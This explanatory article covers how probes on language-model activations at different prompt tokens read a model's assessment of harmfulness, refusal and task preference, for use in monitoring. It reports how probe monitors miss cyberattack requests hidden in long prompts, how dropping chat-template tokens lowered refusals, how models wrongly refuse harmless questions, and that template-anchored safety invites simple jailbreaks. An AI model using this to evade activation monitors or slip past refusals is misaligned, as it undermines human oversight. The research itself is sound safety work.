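# Where to Probe a Language Model's Assessment of a Task Before It Replies

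## What a model holds in its activations before it replies

A large language model is a neural network that continues a prompt one piece of text at a time. It processes the whole prompt before it produces the first piece of its reply. The intermediate numbers it computes along the way, called activations, carry information about the task in the prompt. Researchers read this information with probes, small models that they train to predict some property of a task from the activations alone. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for information about whether a request is harmful. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for information about how strongly a model favours one task over another.

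Reading a model's assessment of a task before it replies could let a developer stop a dangerous answer before the model writes any of it. But a prompt of ordinary length offers thousands of places to take this reading, and a probe can score well at many of them while detecting only the prompt's wording.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, has a list of 262,000 entries. The Gemma documentation's *Tokenizer* page splits "Derinkuyu is an underground city." into eight tokens: three for the rare place name, one for each ordinary word and one for the full stop. Tokens include spaces, so "hello" at the start of a text and "hello" after a space are different entries. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the tokeniser splits numbers into single digits,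 so 27 takes two tokens.

Every token enters the network as a vector, or list of numbers. In Gemma-3-27B, the largest Gemma 3 model, the vector has 5,376 numbers and passes through 62 layers. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives those figures for the pre-trained model. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists the same figures for the instruction-tuned version, which answers chat messages.

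Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from other tokens. The layer computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector of each token it can attend to. The better the query matches a key, the more the corresponding value contributes to the result. Gemma-3-27B runs 32 of these comparisons in parallel in every layer. The MLP is a small network that processes each token's vector separately, so information passes from one token to another only through attention.

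Neither job replaces the vector. Zhao and colleagues write the update at each token as a plain sum:

vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) traces the order of operations in Gemma 3's code. Each layer runs attention, adds the result to the residual stream, then runs the MLP and adds that result too, with a rescaling step before and after both attention and the MLP. The MLP therefore works on activations that already include what attention has just brought in.

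Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its opposite. For example, *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that a three-dimensional subspace of the residual stream in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, indexes the items of a list by position. When many items crowd into that subspace, the model has trouble copying the right one.

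### One prompt, token by token

A chat model receives the user's message inside a template, a fixed frame of special tokens that separates one speaker's text from the other's. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the one for Gemma 3. Each turn consists of an opening marker, the speaker's name, a line break, the text and a closing marker. To get a reply, the software adds the opening of a new turn for the speaker "model" and stops there. The message "What is 2+2?", an example from the technical report, becomes sixteen tokens.

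| Position | Token | Name of the position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the whole sequence | |
| 2 | marker that opens a turn | |
| 3 | "user" | |
| 4 | line break | |
| 5 | "What" | |
| 6 | " is" | |
| 7 | a single space | |
| 8 | "2" | |
| 9 | "+" | |
| 10 | "2" | |
| 11 | "?" | last instruction token |
| 12 | marker that closes a turn | end-of-turn token |
| 13 | line break | |
| 14 | marker that opens a turn | |
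| 15 | "model" | role marker |
| 16 | line break | final prompt token |

The user typed the tokens at positions 5 to 11. Positions 12 to 16 are the turn boundary, whose text is the same in every chat prompt. Their vectors still vary between prompts because attention carries information into them from earlier tokens, which makes them interesting places for a probe.

The line break in the last row is easy to omit. Google lists it as part of the prefix for the model's turn, but the worked example on the same page ends at the word "model". If a prompt follows that example, code that takes its last token reads the role marker instead of the line break.

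Other models use different markers. Gilg and colleagues show that the template of Qwen 3, an open model family from Alibaba, corresponds one-to-one with Gemma's at the turn boundary. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same general design for Gemma 4, but Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces new markers and a turn for system instructions, which Gemma 3 lacks. The names in the table still apply to such templates, but the position numbers and markers differ.

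### What a token can draw on

Attention in these models runs in one direction, so the vector at each position draws only on that position and the ones before it. Training requires this restriction because the network learns by predicting the next token at every position in a text at once, and a position with access to later tokens could copy the answer.

Position 8 in the table, the first "2", shows the effect. "What is 2+2?" and "What is 2 to the power of 90?" share their first eight tokens, so the vectors at position 8 are the same for both prompts in all 62 layers. No probe at that position can distinguish the easy problem from the hard one. A probe at the question mark might, because the vectors there can depend on the whole problem.

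A probe at positions 1 to 4 returns the same value whatever the user wrote, because every Gemma 3 chat prompt begins with the same four tokens. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* discards the opening marker because attention tends to concentrate on that token and its activations can grow abnormally large.

The order of the text also limits what an experiment can show. Gilg and colleagues give the model a persona, such as a mathematician or a villain, and measure how its preferences change. They put the persona description before the task. A description after the task could not have changed the vectors at the task's tokens, and only later tokens could have reflected it.

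Five of every six layers in Gemma 3 attend to at most 1,024 tokens of preceding text, and the sixth attends to the whole context. In a 200-token prompt this makes no difference, because every layer can connect the last token with the first. In a prompt of several thousand tokens, only ten of the 62 layers can do so directly. The others can only relay the information through tokens in between.

The final prompt token can draw on all of the text before it, but its activations may not contain a given piece of information from that text. They consist of only 5,376 numbers per layer, and attention brings in only some of what came before.

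### Prefill, and how many places there are to look

Before it generates anything, the model runs the entire prompt through all its layers in one pass, called the prefill. It computes the probabilities for the first token of the reply from the vector at the final prompt token after the last layer. It then processes one new token at a time, using the keys and values stored during the prefill instead of running the prompt again. At a context of 32,768 tokens, these keys and values take up about 19 gigabytes for Gemma-3-27B, on top of 54 gigabytes for the model itself, going by the memory figures in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*.

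A 200-token prompt in a 62-layer model produces 200 × 62 = 12,400 vectors of 5,376 numbers each, or about 67 million numbers. Some researchers also count the vector that enters the first layer, which makes 63 vectors per token and 12,600 in all. The turn boundary is five tokens long, so it accounts for only 310 of the 12,400 vectors.

A probe normally reads the vector at one such site, a single position in a single layer, and returns a number or a label. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the vector by a fixed weight and add up the results. Researchers find the weights from many prompts for which they already know the right answer. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) is a simple example. It uses 85 prompts and Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. For each prompt,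 it records the final token's vector as it enters the first layer and as it leaves every layer, and it trains a classifier at each of these depths to separate coherent from noncoherent cases. With 2,560 weights and 85 examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labelling, even a random one, so only its accuracy on prompts outside the training set counts as evidence.

The probe is separate from the model and does not change it. Its success shows that the vector contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show whether that information is the model's own evaluation of the task, or whether the model uses it.

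### Does the probe read an assessment, or only content?

Suppose a model is asked to solve a maths problem whose story is about cheese. The prompt's content is what anyone could recover from it without the model's own evaluation, such as that the topic is maths, that the story mentions cheese, that there are numbers in it, and that it calls for a single answer. An assessment is information about how the task relates to this model in this context, such as whether the model favours the problem over other tasks or will get the answer right. Gilg and colleagues draw a similar distinction with the example of an ice cream, which a model may represent as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation).

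Suppose a probe for preference gives a maths problem a high score. The probe may have detected that the model favours this problem. Or the model may favour maths in general, and the probe may have learnt to recognise equations. Both explanations predict nearly the same scores on an ordinary set of tasks, so high accuracy doesn't show which is correct.

To test whether a probe reads a model's assessment of a task or only the task's topic, researchers can keep the task the same and change the model's preferences. Gilg and colleagues placed sentences such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious" before tasks that involved both subjects, and swapped the two preferences in other runs. A probe that recognised only the topic would give a task the same score each time, but the changes in the score followed the changes in the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88. This is good evidence that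 the probe reads an assessment, but it isn't conclusive, because the probe could be responding to the wording of the added sentence. The researchers answer that the sentence sets up two competing considerations and leaves open which one wins. A careful reader might still guess the winner from the text, which is one reason to train a comparison probe on the output of a separate text model.

The chance of success depends on the model as well as the text of the problem. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the smallest instruction-tuned model scores 48.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the 27B model scores 89.0%. The same problem can therefore be too hard for one model and routine for the other, and its text alone doesn't determine which models can solve it. But the text does indicate how hard a problem is in general, so a probe can still predict success fairly well from content alone.

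Harmfulness is an awkward case because a separate text classifier can flag most harmful requests from their wording. A harmfulness probe measures the model's assessment only to the extent that its output tracks how that model interprets the request in context, including when that interpretation differs from what the wording suggests.

### Does the position store a summary, or merely hold readable information?

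Suppose a user offers the model a choice between the maths problem and an essay, the model picks the problem, and a probe accurately reads the model's assessment of the problem at the end-of-turn token. Earlier layers may have condensed the comparison into that position, where the computation behind the reply picks it up. If so, replacing the vector there with one from a run in which the model preferred the essay should change the choice. Alternatively, the reply may draw directly on the tokens of the problem and the essay. The information at the end-of-turn token would then be a by-product, and replacing it would not change the choice, however accurate the probe was.

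The architecture alone guarantees that some vectors cannot influence the reply, even if a probe can read the model's preference from them very well. Each layer's attention works on vectors from the layer below, so no layer uses the output of layer 62, the last layer. At the final prompt token, that output determines the first token of the reply. At the end-of-turn token, it only predicts the next prompt token, which is already there, so the model discards the prediction.

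A readable signal may be enough for a monitor that flags requests, but explaining why the model chose as it did requires evidence that the signal affects the choice. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues replaced the activations at the end-of-turn token with those from a run that showed the same two tasks in reverse order. More than half of the choices flipped when they did this at any single layer from 28 to 34. Almost none flipped at layer 35, although the preference remained readable at that token well past that layer.

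The two questions are independent. The end-of-turn token might well store the fact that the request is about maths, and the reply might depend on that fact. The position would then hold a summary of the request's content but no assessment of the task.

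## Measuring the assessment and fitting the probe

A probe learns to reproduce the labels on its training examples, so the meaning of its score depends on where those labels come from. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email to use in a company's security training. A human annotator might mark the request harmful. The model might write the email anyway, but pick almost any other task if it had the choice. Probes trained on labels for harmfulness, refusal and preference would then give the same request quite different scores without any of them being wrong.

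### Choosing a label

Harmfulness labels come from people or, increasingly, from other language models. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10, and its confidence in that rating on the same scale. They then dropped conversations with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. Human annotators agreed well with GPT-4o, but the researchers acknowledge that their probes may simply have learnt what GPT-4o rates as high-stakes. They filtered the test data in the same way, so their results don't cover borderline cases.

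Refusal labels, unlike outside labels, are specific to each model, because researchers run each prompt through the model and record whether it refuses. But the same behaviour can have several causes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran into this problem with a label they called "unknown". They collected six answers from each of three models to each of 4,000 factual questions, with "I don't know" allowed, and labelled a question unknown if none of the six was correct. The model had abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions with this label. A probe for "unknown" therefore mostly separated questions the model declined from questions it got right, and was trained on few confident mistakes.

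Behaviour also varies from one run to the next. If a model gets a question right 15% of the time, five sampled answers will all be wrong with probability 0.85⁵, or 44%.

Refusal labels are also limited for studying preferences because they put every task the model accepts into one class. A maths problem and a cover letter both count as "not refused", even if the model consistently picks one over the other. Choices between tasks show which one the model prefers, but researchers have to turn thousands of choices into one number per task.

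### From choices to utilities

Gilg and colleagues measured a model's assessment of 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real ChatGPT conversations, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks in one prompt and had it choose which to complete. They randomised the order of each pair so that a tendency to pick the first option would not systematically favour any task.

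To each task they then fitted a utility, written μ, with a Thurstonian model. The model assumes that the value of a task varies a little from one comparison to the next. In every comparison, task A gets the value μA plus some random noise, task B gets μB plus noise, and the higher value wins. If the noise follows a bell curve and the difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of choosing A is

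P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Equal utilities give 50%. A gap of 0.5 gives Φ(0.5) = 69%, and a gap of 1 gives Φ(1) = 84%.

The formula also predicts some comparisons from others. If the model picks A over B 69% of the time and B over C 69% of the time, the two utility gaps of 0.5 add up to 1, so it should pick A over C 84% of the time. A set of 6,000 tasks forms almost 18 million pairs, which is far too many to test, but utilities fitted to a much smaller number of observed choices can predict the rest.

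Fitting works by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. In symbols, the software maximises

Σ log Φ(μ of the chosen task − μ of the rejected task)

over all comparisons. With only two tasks, of which A wins seven comparisons out of ten, the best gap is the one for which Φ equals 0.7, or about 0.52. With thousands of tasks, each utility has to fit many comparisons at once. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities can reproduce all three preferences, and the fit settles on a compromise.

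The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every task's utility changes nothing, and a utility of zero has no special meaning. Gilg and colleagues also treat the scale as arbitrary and standardise the utilities before comparing personas.

The result could also depend on which tasks are in the pool. Gilg and colleagues checked this by removing each of the five collections in turn and refitting everything. The utilities were fairly robust, with new values for the remaining tasks correlating with the old ones at between 0.931 and 0.990. The probe's exact direction depended more on the choice of tasks. The cosine similarity between old and new weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, fell to 0.705 when they left out the Alpaca collection of instruction-following tasks.

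### Why the probe never sees two tasks together

Gilg and colleagues derived the utilities from prompts with two tasks. To collect activations, they sent the model each task alone, as an ordinary request, and recorded the activation vector at the end-of-turn token. They trained the probe to predict the task's utility from that vector. To predict a choice between two tasks, one runs the probe on each task's prompt separately and compares the scores.

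This separation rules out one simple explanation of the probe's success. When a prompt contains two tasks, the activations may already reflect which one the model is about to write about, and a probe could detect that without reading any evaluation. A prompt with a single task gives the probe no such choice to detect. If a probe can still predict how the task fares against others, the activations must contain the relevant information even when the model isn't comparing tasks. That information might still be about the task's content, such as its topic, rather than the model's evaluation of it.

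The separation also has a drawback. A task might look better next to a dull alternative than an exciting one, and a score computed from one task alone cannot reflect that.

### Ridge, logistic and difference-of-means probes

A linear probe predicts utility as w · x + b, where x is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each of its numbers and b is a constant. Gilg and colleagues fitted w by ridge regression, which minimises

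Σ (μ − w · x − b)² + α‖w‖²

over the training tasks. The first part is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength is α. The fit needs this penalty because the 5,376 weights for Gemma-3-27B outnumber the 4,000 training utilities. If X is the matrix of activations and μ the list of utilities, both with their averages subtracted, the solution has a closed form: w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀμ.

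Gilg and colleagues split the 6,000 tasks into 4,000 for fitting the weights, 1,000 for choosing α and 1,000 for testing. At layer 32, the correlation between predicted and fitted utility on tasks outside the training set was as follows:

| Penalty α | Validation r |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.865 |
| 4,642 | 0.870 |
| 21,544 | 0.862 |

Changing the penalty more than twentyfold moved the correlation by only 0.008, so the result depends little on this setting. But correlation is unaffected by scale, so a probe can rank tasks well even if the gaps between its scores give inaccurate choice probabilities.

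For yes-or-no labels the usual choice is a logistic probe. It turns the same weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

and training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 or 0. A confident wrong answer costs far more than a hesitant one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used this loss to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The output p looks like a probability but need not behave like one. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated, and when they passed uncertain cases to a larger model, they took those closest to the median score instead of those closest to 0.5.

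The difference of means needs no training at all. It averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples and subtracts:

w = mean(x when y = 1) − mean(x when y = 0)

The difference of means ignores how widely the examples in each class spread. For example, suppose activations have just two numbers. The class averages differ by 1 in both, but within each class the first number has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference of means weights both equally, so variation in the first number obscures the clearer class difference in the second. If each number follows a bell curve within each class and the two vary independently, a random positive example outscores a random negative one 75% of the time. Dividing each weight by its number's variance within a class raises this to 93%. This percentage is the AUROC, a common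 measure for probes, on which chance is 50%.

Sadeghi and Becker studied the range between these two solutions with the formula

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × difference of means

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. A very large λ gives back the plain difference of means, and a small one corrects fully for the spread. Ridge regression on labels of 0 and 1 yields the same family of directions, with α in the role of λ, so the choice between a ridge probe and a difference of means is largely a choice of penalty. A logistic probe approaches the corrected direction when both classes have the same bell-shaped spread and examples are plentiful.

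In three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the corrected direction detected truthfulness and sentiment with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But the ranking changed when Sadeghi and Becker tested steering, adding a direction to the activations to see whether behaviour changed. For truthfulness, the best direction for detection had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means.

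Ridge regression suits a numerical target such as utility, and a logistic probe suits a binary label. When labelled examples are scarce, the difference of means is a sensible start because it requires estimating only two averages. It is also a sensible start when the purpose is steering.

### Reading many tokens at once

Each of these formulas takes one vector, but a prompt has one for every token. Gilg and colleagues used the vector at a single position, while much of the work on monitoring combines vectors from the whole sequence. In the following table, xₜ is the vector at token t.

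| Readout | Score for the prompt |
|---|---|
| Last token | w · x at the final token |
| Mean | average of w · xₜ over all tokens |
| Maximum | largest w · xₜ |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest average of w · xₜ in any window of fixed length |
| Learned attention | Σ aₜ (v · xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ) |

The attention readout has two sets of weights. The query q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what each token contributes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training q and v together.

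Because the probe is linear, averaging the token vectors before scoring gives the same result as averaging the token scores. With the maximum, the order can change the result. McKenzie and colleagues take the largest token score, while *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value of each number in the vector separately. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with vectors (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and both probe weights are 1. Each token scores 0, so the largest score is 0. The separate maxima form the vector (3, 3), which scores 6 even though neither token has that vector. Results for "max pooling" are therefore comparable only if they use the same version.

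*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) says that pooling tokens can recover information that no single position retains. McKenzie and colleagues found support for this in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. Probes that pooled tokens by attention, mean or a related softmax method did best, while last-token probes did consistently poorly. Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on context spread throughout it. Learned attention did only slightly better than the plain mean, and with little training data the mean did best.

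No readout is best for every task, so the readout is one of the settings to test. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token beat the maximum for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, which scores text on environmental, social and governance themes, got its best results from the last token for the environmental theme and from the maximum for the other two. For preference in Gemma, the mean over the task's tokens did worse than a single position at the turn boundary.

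The differences are much larger in long prompts. Suppose one token in a prompt gets a query score of 2 and a value of 5, and every other token gets 0 for both. In a prompt of three tokens, averaging the values gives 1.67, attention gives 3.94 and the maximum gives 5. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the maximum is still 5, but the average drops to 0.0005 and attention to 0.004, because thousands of irrelevant tokens each take a small share of the weight.

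Kramár and colleagues observed this effect in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained probes on short prompts, then hid requests for cyberattacks in very long prompts full of ordinary code.

| Readout | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum for each attention head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
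| Attention within a 10-token window, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The maximum catches nearly every hidden attack but raises more false alarms, because each extra token is another chance for an accidental high score. The windowed version keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the extra false alarms. Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. Disguised requests are a separate problem because their wording misleads the probe.

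A readout can also combine layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, summarise the tokens within each layer and then combine the summaries. Their smallest learned version has about 100,000 trainable parameters and their largest has up to 35 million. This is an advantage for a monitor that only has to be accurate, but a drawback for a study of what the model itself represents, because a probe of that size can compute an answer from scattered information that the model never combined. It also doesn't show which position or layer holds the information.

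### Choosing among many probes

Gilg and colleagues considered four ways to extract a vector, three at the turn boundary and one averaged over the task, and they swept 20 layers in one experiment. Trying all four at all 20 layers would produce 80 probes, or 240 with three penalty strengths, and the best score among that many probes is partly due to luck.

A probe that has learnt nothing and labels 100 yes-or-no examples at random has a 2.8% chance of getting 60 or more right. Among 80 such probes, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.972⁸⁰, or about 90%, if their results are independent. A researcher who reported only the best probe would seem to have found a weak signal at one particular token and layer.

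For good probes the distortion is smaller but still matters. With 1,000 validation tasks and a true correlation of 0.87, the measured correlation typically varies by about 0.008. Among 80 equally good probes with independent errors, the best would appear to have a correlation of about 0.89. The actual inflation is smaller because probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors on the same tasks. But the three turn-boundary positions in Gemma differed by less than 0.01, too little to tell which is best from one set of tasks.

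The remedy is to split the data into three sets. The researcher fits the probe's weights on the training set, chooses the position, layer, readout and penalty on the validation set, and measures the chosen probe once on the test set. If the researcher then changes a setting because of the test result, the test set has become another validation set. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) uses this arrangement for its mean and last-token probes, with up to 20,000 examples for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing.

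One run of comparisons produces the utilities of all its tasks together, so an error in one task's utility can spread to the tasks it was compared with. Training and test utilities from the same run could therefore share errors. To avoid this, Gilg and colleagues evaluated the probe on separate tasks with utilities from an independent run. The correlation was about 0.867, close to the 0.870 from validation, and it stayed high on topics absent from training.

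McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training data into five parts, trained on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been scored. They then compared readouts on development data, where attention scored highest, with an AUROC above 0.95. On the test data, the softmax readout scored slightly higher than attention. If they had used the test data to choose a readout, they would have chosen a different one and had no unused data left to check it on.

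The random starting point for training is also a choice. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical starting point, this lowered a weighted test error by 0.008 on average (median 0.003). By comparison, switching from the mean readout to the best type of probe lowered the error from 0.064 to 0.025. For many types, another starting point would have done much better on the test data than the selected one, but they could have found it only by looking at the test results.

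## Choosing a token at the end of the prompt

Researchers who probe a single activation vector usually take it from one of the last few tokens of the prompt, because those tokens can draw on everything the user wrote. Which token they choose can change what the probe measures. If a model mistakenly refuses a harmless request, the activations at the last word of the request may represent it as harmless, while the activations a few tokens later already indicate a refusal.

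The table lists five possible readings, again with the prompt "What is 2+2?" in Gemma 3's template.

| Reading | Where it is | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the task's tokens | "What" to "?" | |
| Last instruction token | "?" | more of the user's text, or the end of the turn |
| End-of-turn token | marker that closes the user's turn | always a line break |
| Role marker | "model" | always a line break |
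| Final prompt token | line break | the first token of the reply |

A model learns by predicting the next token, so the last column roughly shows what each vector has to contain. The vector at the final prompt token has to determine how the reply begins. At the end-of-turn token and the role marker, the model can predict the next token without information about the task.

### Preference at the turn boundary

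Gilg and colleagues compared four of these readings for preference, leaving out the last instruction token. In Gemma-3-27B, the end-of-turn token, the role marker and the final prompt token scored within 0.01 of each other, and the average over the task's tokens was visibly worse. Across 20 layers, the correlation with held-out task utilities peaked at 0.835 for the role marker and 0.825 for the end-of-turn token.

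In Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model, the role marker and the final prompt token did slightly better than the end-of-turn token. Gilg and colleagues therefore used the final prompt token for Qwen and the end-of-turn token for Gemma. The Qwen probe reached a correlation of 0.943 on new tasks. In a smaller experiment on Qwen, they used the end-of-turn token and got a correlation of 0.946. The two figures come from different evaluations, but they suggest that the choice of token makes little difference.

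Probes at different turn-boundary positions also learn nearly the same direction, at least from the middle layers onwards. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the positions share one direction and that choosing the best position improves the probe only slightly. This would make sense if the model writes the information at one boundary token and attention copies it to the tokens that follow.

The average is a weak comparison because most of its vectors come from tokens before the end of the task, and a token's vector cannot depend on later tokens. In "What is 2+2?", only the last two of the seven vectors can depend on the whole sum.

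One way to make an average more informative is to leave out the early tokens. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic averaged activations over short stories to find directions for emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started each average at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They also applied the resulting probes to the tokens of 64 activities, each placed after the words "How would you feel about" in a question. The reading for "blissful" had a correlation of 0.71 with how strongly the model preferred an activity in pairwise choices, so the tokens of a task can carry a good deal of information about preference. But the question's opening words came before the activity, so they could affect the vectors at the activity's tokens.

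The last instruction token would be a fairer comparison for the turn boundary. Like the boundary tokens, it can draw on the whole task, but it comes before the template text that follows. If a probe there did as well as one at the end-of-turn token, the template would add nothing to the reading. If it did worse, the model would probably be condensing the information only after the user's text ends. Gilg and colleagues say that the turn boundary carries the strongest linear signal for preference, but their comparison with the average doesn't show which is true.

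One disadvantage of the last instruction token is that it differs from prompt to prompt. It may be a question mark, a full stop, a closing bracket or half of a rare name, and part of its vector reflects which token it is. The end-of-turn token is the same in every prompt, so its vector contains less irrelevant variation. The last instruction token also comes before any definite sign that the user has finished, since a prompt like "Write a poem about my cat" could still continue with "'s funeral".

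### Harmfulness before the template, refusal after it

Zhao and colleagues compared the last instruction token with the final prompt token for harmfulness and refusal. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. They first gave the models harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection and left out all the template tokens after the user's text, so the model had to begin its reply directly from the last instruction token.

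| Model | Refusals with the template tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

For example, Llama 2 refused to write a fake news article about a political candidate when the template was complete, but without the closing tokens it wrote one with a headline about embezzlement.

The drop suggests that the models form part of their refusal at the template tokens. But most refusals survived, so the information needed to refuse must often be available by the end of the user's text. The test also changes more than where the reply starts, because without the closing tokens the model has no sign that the user's turn is over and may continue the text as a document instead of answering as an assistant. Zhao and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot",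 which would miss refusals worded in unusual ways.

To find out what the two positions contain, the researchers sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. The two properties usually go together, so a probe trained on refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones could be detecting either. The model's mistakes separate them. For example, Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless finance question from XSTest, which is a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words. To find the opposite mistake, harmful requests that a model accepts, the researchers used AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Sorry-Bench.

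At each position and layer, they averaged the vectors of the refused harmful requests to get one centre, and those of the accepted harmless requests to get another. They then scored every mistaken case by its cosine similarity to the two centres:

s = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

Here h is the vector of the request. Suppose the question about options has a similarity of 0.7 to the refused harmful centre and 0.8 to the accepted harmless centre. Its score is −0.1, so it belongs with the harmless requests even though the model refused it. The average scores of the two kinds of mistake came out as follows:

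| Request | Nearer centre at the last instruction token | Nearer centre at the final prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, the requests cluster by harmfulness regardless of how the model responds, but at the final prompt token they cluster by refusal, whether or not they are harmful. This pattern appeared in all three models, although in Llama 2 the requests clustered by refusal only in later layers.

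Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis for tokens just before the end of the user's text and for every template token after it, averaging over layers 9 to 20. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in all three models. In Qwen 2 and Llama 3, adding the direction from this token to the activations also had the strongest effect on the model's judgement of harm.

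AdvBench supplied accepted harmful requests for the last instruction token, because the models accept many of its requests when the template tokens are left out. With the full template, the models refuse nearly all of these, so the cases for the final prompt token had to come largely from Sorry-Bench, which includes kinds of request that models often accept. The two positions may therefore have been tested on different requests, and some of those used at the final prompt token may have been less clearly harmful.

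A further analysis of Llama 2 avoids most of this problem because it scores each request at both positions. The harmless requests the model refused had low harmfulness scores at the last instruction token. Many, but not all, of the harmful requests it accepted had positive scores there.

The averages also hide how often the reading is wrong for a single request. Zhao and colleagues turned the score at the last instruction token into a classifier, averaged over all layers, with centres computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. On the two kinds of mistake it got these proportions right:

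| Model | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

The classifier is good at recognising harmless requests that a model refuses by mistake. It is much less reliable for harmful requests that a model accepts, and in Qwen 2 it misses almost half of them. Some of the missed requests may be ones that people label as harmful but the model represents as fairly mild. In those cases, the classifier could be reading the model's assessment accurately while disagreeing with the label. The results don't distinguish this from classifier error.

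The harmfulness direction also varies more between kinds of request than the refusal direction does. In Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for refusal. A probe at the last instruction token therefore needs training examples from every kind of harm it has to detect. On a public set of moderation examples, the Qwen 2 classifier recognised only 21.5% of the sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added a few such examples to the harmful centre, the classifier recognised 94.1%.

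These results are compatible with the ones for preference, where three positions gave almost the same answer, because those positions all come after the user's text. The harmfulness and refusal results instead compare a token in the user's text with one in the template. An ordinary set of prompts would also have hidden the difference between these two tokens. If a model refuses nearly all harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones, refusal predicts harmfulness very well, so a probe for harmfulness will score well at either token.

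The same overlap could affect preference. Gilg and colleagues' tasks include many harmful requests, which the model tends to rank low and refuse. Some of the signal at the turn boundary might come from the upcoming refusal, and it's hard to say how much without a reading at the last instruction token.

### Safety decisions anchored in the template

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, suspected that models come to rely too heavily on the template when deciding whether a request is safe to answer. They call this template-anchored safety alignment and report that it is widespread among safety-trained models. In their account, the decision depends on information the model gathers in the template region, which helps explain why models are vulnerable to fairly simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse).

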